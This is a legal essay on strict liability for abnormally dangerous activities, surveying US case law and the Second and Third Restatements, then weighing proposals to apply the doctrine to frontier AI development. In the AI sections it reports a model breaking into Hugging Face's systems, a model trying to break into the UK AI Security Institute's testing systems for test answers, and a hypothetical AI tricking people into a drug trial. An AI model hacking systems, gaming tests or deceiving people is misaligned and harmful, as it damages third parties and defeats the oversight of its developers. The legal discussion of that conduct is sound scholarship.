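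New Jersey's supreme court has described activities more narrowly. In *Ventron* (1983), mercury from a processing plant had polluted a creek and a tidal estuary. The court abandoned the state's 1876 rejection of *Rylands* and held that there was no safe way to dispose of mercury "by simply dumping it onto land or into water." It reasoned similarly in 1991 about radium waste left on a city lot. Boston points out that if the court had considered how manufacturers manage mercury or radium generally, it could have found that care might have prevented the harm.

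The speeding example is a good reason to leave a defendant's mistakes out of the description of the activity. It fits the radium case less well, because the company chose to dispose of its waste by dumping it, whereas a gasoline leak is a failure of storage.

### Common usage, location and value

Courts disagree about whom to count when they decide whether an activity is common. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), the Washington Supreme Court held that public fireworks displays were not in common usage, because few people put them on, though many watch. In *Cadena* (1998), an Illinois appeals court counted the spectators and the towns that hold displays, and reached the opposite conclusion. The judges who called gas pipes and filling stations common had also looked at how many people rely on them. Oregon's supreme court has said that a dangerous activity is common if nearly everyone does it "or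 expects to have it done for him." That test makes sense for heating gas but is harder to apply to fireworks, which people can do without.

The two fireworks courts also drew different conclusions from fireworks regulation. Washington required display operators to have at least $1 million in insurance or a bond, and the court inferred that legislators considered displays dangerous even with precautions. The Illinois court noted that its legislature had regulated fireworks without calling them ultrahazardous. According to PastPaperHero's *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp.*, a student case brief, the Washington court also held that the insurance statute imposed strict liability by itself.

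The Oregon definition of common usage comes from *Koos v. Roth* (1982). A grass-seed farmer burned the straw on his field after plowing a protective strip around it and bringing in water tanks. A whirlwind probably carried the fire to the neighboring farm, where it did $8,017 of damage. The farmer and several industry groups stressed the importance of the grass-seed business to Oregon, but Justice Linde refused to consider it. He wrote that people who profit from an activity and people endangered by it will value it differently, and that judges have no legal basis for choosing between their views. He added that an activity's value does not settle who should pay for the damage, because the loss is a cost of the activity whoever bears it. Linde also thought that a suitable location should help a defendant only if it makes serious harm less likely.

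In *Gallagher*, the pile-driving case, Rubin gave both value and location much more weight. Developers building townhouses had driven piles into Baltimore's Inner Harbor, 325 feet from Michela Gallagher's house, which dated from shortly before the War of 1812. A jury awarded her $55,189.14 for damage to the house, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and Rubin upheld that decision. He thought the damage too minor to show a risk of serious harm. He also reasoned that pile driving was the only way to build there, that the harbor was an obvious place for it, and that redeveloping the old shipyard had great value to Maryland.

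Rubin also thought that care could control the risk, because the developers had monitored the vibrations, and those near Gallagher's house never exceeded a tenth of the engineers' limit. This evidence supports Gallagher at least as well. If such weak vibrations damaged her house, as the jury found, care had not removed the risk. The small scale of the harm is a better reason for the ruling, though the family in *Dyer* also sued over cracks. Courts in Connecticut, Minnesota and Washington have imposed strict liability for pile driving, while courts in Massachusetts and Illinois have refused.

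### Which harms count

Under section 519 of the Second Restatement, even a blaster is strictly liable only for the kind of harm "the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous." The *Koos* opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook, cites *Gronn v. Rogers Construction* (1960), an Oregon case in which the noise of blasting frightened some mink, which died. The court denied strict liability because such deaths have nothing to do with what makes explosives dangerous. For harm of that sort, a plaintiff has to prove negligence or find some other claim.

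An unusual cause does not necessarily relieve a defendant of strict liability. The companies in *Yukon Equipment* argued that the thieves' crime should relieve them of liability, but Matthews disagreed. He reasoned that intruders had broken into the companies' magazines at least six times before, so it was not extraordinary that thieves would destroy one to hide evidence of their theft, and that an explosion was exactly the danger of storing explosives. The victims did not have to show that the details were foreseeable.

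Some judges have been more willing to excuse a defendant when an outsider causes the accident. Justice Rosellini joined the ruling in *Siegler* but wrote separately that the trucking company should not be strictly liable if another driver had negligently hit the tanker. The Washington court relied on that remark in *New Meadows*, although Rosellini dissented. On that view, strict liability would not cover some of the accidents that a careful trucker is least able to prevent.

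## The Third Restatement's two conditions, and whether AI development would meet them

The Third Restatement replaced Prosser's six factors with two conditions, and an activity must meet both. Under section 20, which Shavell quotes from the 2010 text, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if:

- it creates a foreseeable and "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care; and
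- it "is not one of common usage."

"Everyone" includes potential victims, so an activity does not qualify if their ordinary care would make it safe. Location is now addressed only in the comments. The Third Restatement drops value to the community, the factor that Page Keeton attacked in 1964.

In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, Simons quotes the drafters' 2005 explanation that an activity's value helps a court decide whether anyone should be doing it at all, which is a question about negligence. In their view, once the court accepts that the activity is reasonable, its value has little direct bearing on who should pay for the accidents. Common activities tend to be valuable, but the drafters thought only their commonness counted against strict liability.

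Driving is in common usage because so many people drive. Under comment j, an activity carried on by a single company can also qualify if it is "pervasive within the community." One company may supply all of a town's gas, for example, but its pipes reach most homes, so most people have a connection to the activity. The 2005 draft extended the idea to activities that are merely familiar, because people tend to accept familiar risks and fear new ones. The reporters' notes list dams, crop irrigation, fireworks and the transport of hazardous substances among the activities that courts have found common, although courts have split on some of those listed.

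Section 24 removes strict liability when the victim approached the activity to get some benefit from it. If a zoo animal escapes and injures a neighbor, the zoo is strictly liable, but an injured visitor must prove negligence. A landowner who hires a blaster must also prove negligence if the blasting damages the landowner's house. The switching line in *Indiana Harbor* would probably have lost under this rule too, since it handled the tank car for pay. Sykes reached much the same result by arguing that the line had accepted the risk.

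### Reasons that reach further than the rule

Earlier Restatements barely explained why dangerous activities should carry strict liability. Simons finds six reasons in the Third Restatement. Two concern incentives: strict liability encourages precautions even when a victim could not prove they were missing, and it makes people consider how much of the activity to carry on. The other four concern fairness. A blaster imposes a risk on neighbors who do not impose one in return, and gains a benefit they do not share. The drafters also thought that a blaster is almost the sole cause of the damage, and that courts should respect the community's sense of fairness.

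Simons rejects the argument about sole causes because a driver who has a heart attack and hits a pedestrian is the sole cause of the injury in the same everyday sense, yet is not strictly liable. He thinks the other reasons are plausible but would justify a much wider rule. Drivers, for example, impose one-sided risks on people who never drive, and golfers do the same to passers-by. But blasting is the model case for strict liability even though almost everyone benefits from cheaper construction.

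He also finds comment j hard to defend. A gas customer counts as connected to the gas company's activity, but a homeowner next to a blasting site apparently isn't connected to the blasting. He argues that if the difference is that the customer benefits, benefit should be the test.

Simons suspects that courts and drafters accept strict liability only where it will not cost much, and he wants them to admit it. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the case law better than the official reasons do. Those reasons would also justify strict liability for driving, for example, where it would be very expensive.

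### The dispute over common usage

Shavell would keep the danger condition and drop the common-usage condition. Strict liability might lead a blasting company to train its workers better, regardless of how many other companies use explosives. Exempting common activities therefore gives up this benefit where it would arise most often. Motor vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States in 2015, but American drivers are generally liable for such deaths only if the drivers were negligent.

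He concludes that the First Restatement's advisers devised the condition, perhaps as a convenient way to limit strict liability. He found no discussion of it in the minutes of their meetings up to 1933. The condition first appears in a draft from August 1934, and the minutes for 1934 to 1938 are missing, so the advisers' reasons are unknown.

Shavell found no other country with a common-usage condition. In the *Cambridge Water* case (1994), the House of Lords held that a tannery was not liable for pollution it could not have foreseen, but added that storing chemicals would not be exempt merely because tanneries commonly did it. In France, people are usually strictly liable for harm done by things under their control, and the leading case, from 1930, concerned a delivery truck. Germany offers weaker support because its civil code leaves strict liability almost entirely to the legislature,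 leaving German courts little strict liability to restrict.

Defenders of the condition usually argue that strict liability would discourage useful activities. Shavell replies with his activity-level argument that strict liability discourages only activities that do more harm than good. He accepts that this argument fails when outsiders share the benefit. Suppose a blasting job causes $5,000 of expected harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to people other than the company and its customer. The company should then face a net charge of $4,000. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence, so Shavell would combine strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy.

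That works in theory, but a court cannot pay subsidies. Without a subsidy, as Shavell acknowledges, the better rule depends on the size of the harm and of the outside benefits.

George Fletcher, a legal theorist, offered a defense based on fairness. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so none of them has a special claim to compensation when no one was negligent. Shavell replies that many common activities, such as running a railroad, impose risks in only one direction. Even where risks are mutual, strict liability can leave everyone better off. For example, suppose farmers who burn their fields sometimes set fire to each other's land, which costs each of them $500 a year. A precaution costing each farmer $100 a year would prevent the fires, but courts cannot tell whether a farmer took it. Strict liability would give the farmers a reason to take it, which negligence law does not, and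 would save each of them $400 a year.

Others defend the common usage condition by arguing that potential victims know about common activities and protect themselves. Shavell points out that if this makes an activity safe, the activity already fails the danger condition and needs no separate exemption. He seems right that the common usage condition does little to identify where strict liability would prevent accidents. It does keep strict liability narrow, which may be why it has lasted.

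### The proposals for AI

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should impose strict liability for developing these systems, as they do for blasting or keeping a tiger. In a negligence case, a court would consider whether the developer had skipped some established precaution. It would probably not consider whether the developer should have trained or released the system at all, which is Shavell's activity-level problem again.

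*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) makes a similar argument from an incident reported in July 2026. OpenAI had tested an advanced model with few safeguards, and the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in one of at least four such breaches. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known loss, the answers to a test of how well AI systems exploit software flaws, was minor.

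Porcaro thinks some risk of this kind will remain whatever safeguards developers use. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in such a fast-changing field. Under his proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full damage.

Porcaro wrote in late July 2026 that it was "a matter of time" before someone tried this argument in court, so no American court seems to have ruled on it by then. Section 20 dates from 2010, long before these systems existed. Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have begun to hear the first major group of injury suits over general-purpose models, and that legislatures have started to pass statutes on developers' liability. Those statutes mostly respond to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged.

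### How much risk would remain

Developers would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement, which Weil cites, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

It is harder to show that the risk stays high when developers are careful. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable, so a company can follow every accepted practice and still leave a serious danger. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says more cautiously that frontier development "could conceivably" qualify, for instance if systems became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. The 2026 breaches suggest that systems can now do this. The paper also warns that courts rarely add activities to the list, which agrees with Boston's finding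 that judges usually think care is enough.

OpenAI's breaches are poor evidence of the residual risk because the model had few safeguards. A defendant could reply, as Posner did about the tank car, that carelessness caused the accident. The plaintiff could not avoid that reply by defining the activity as "testing hacking models without safeguards," which would be like defining a gas station's activity as storing gasoline in worn-out tanks. A plaintiff needs to show how often models cause harm when developers take every recognized precaution. Porcaro mentions one relevant case, in which a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's testing systems to find the answers to an impossible test, but one attempt does not establish a rate.

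If nobody can make a system safe, the reasonable course may be to withhold it, and releasing it would then be negligent. In that case, strict liability would add to negligence law only because, as Weil points out, courts seldom hold that the release itself was negligent.

### Physical harm and common usage

Section 20 covers risks of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property, and stealing test answers causes neither. Porcaro concedes this but thinks courts might extend the rule, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical damage. Weil's examples, the shutdown of a city's power grid and an attack with a biological weapon, fit the rule much better. But if a court classed AI development as abnormally dangerous because of such disasters, a developer might still not be strictly liable for stolen data, since data theft is not the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally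 dangerous. The blaster whose noise frightened the mink escaped strict liability for a similar reason.

Whether AI development is in common usage depends on which activity the court considers. Only a few companies train frontier models, which favors strict liability. But many people and businesses use those models, and a developer could compare itself to the gas company in comment j, whose activity is common because its pipes reach most homes. The comparison is strongest for a chatbot that is already part of ordinary life, and weak for a model that a company is still testing internally, because the public has no connection to that model. OpenAI's breaches happened during testing, so common usage would be a weak defense, although the harm was not the kind that strict liability covers.

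### Harm that comes through users

Many of the feared harms would involve someone outside the company, such as a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically refuse to impose strict liability on manufacturers for dangerous objects they have sold or otherwise transferred. This is close to Posner's distinction between making a chemical and shipping it. Courts may also excuse a developer if the misuse was unforeseeable, and some have protected gun makers even when misuse was foreseeable.

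An AI developer may keep more control than a chemical manufacturer. Ramakrishnan explains that a company running a model on its own computers can monitor requests, change the model's behavior and suspend users. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up that control, and malicious users can easily strip out the safeguards. If courts applied the rule about sold objects, strict liability would be easier to impose on a company that kept control than on one that published its weights. That would be strange, because publishing may be riskier, and it would give developers a reason to publish.

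Section 24 would probably exclude many strict liability claims by users, so the doctrine would mainly protect third parties. People who consult a chatbot for advice or company are seeking a benefit from it. If the conversation leads to their injury, they or their families would need to prove negligence or find some other claim.

### Liability or regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should have a supporting role, and would prefer safety regulation if they had to choose. They note that victims may not be able to trace an injury to a particular model, or even know that AI was involved. Damages cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than everything it owns. Courts decide cases slowly, and a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe may not respond to the threat of liability. Strict liability could also discourage developers from work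 that largely benefits other people. They still want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to add to the pressure on companies afterwards. They think strict liability deserves study where negligence would be hard to judge.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that the basic problem is that developers do not bear the risks they create, which liability addresses directly. Regulators know less than the companies do, and they can require established safety methods more easily than encourage new ones. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for better methods, while negligence law requires only those that already exist. Like Shavell, Weil would use subsidies to reward benefits to outsiders. He agrees that judge-made law may be too slow, and wants legislatures to impose strict liability in advance and require developers to carry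 insurance.

He proposes extra damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million.

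This answers the objection about companies' limited assets, but only if warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes. It would also require a major change in the law, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times the actual harm. Here the extra award would be 200 times the actual harm. The 0.2 percent is the weakest part of the proposal, because nobody currently has a reliable way to estimate it. Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and must do so before any accident provides evidence.

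In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues instead for improving negligence law, which he thinks takes better account of the benefits that developers create for others. Under his proposal, if a model did something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. Victims could also recover for some purely economic losses in such cases. He warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that regulation is urgently needed as well.

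His proposal might help a company in Hugging Face's position more than section 20 would, because a model that breaks into another company's computers is behaving much like a criminal, and the victim would not have to show physical harm.
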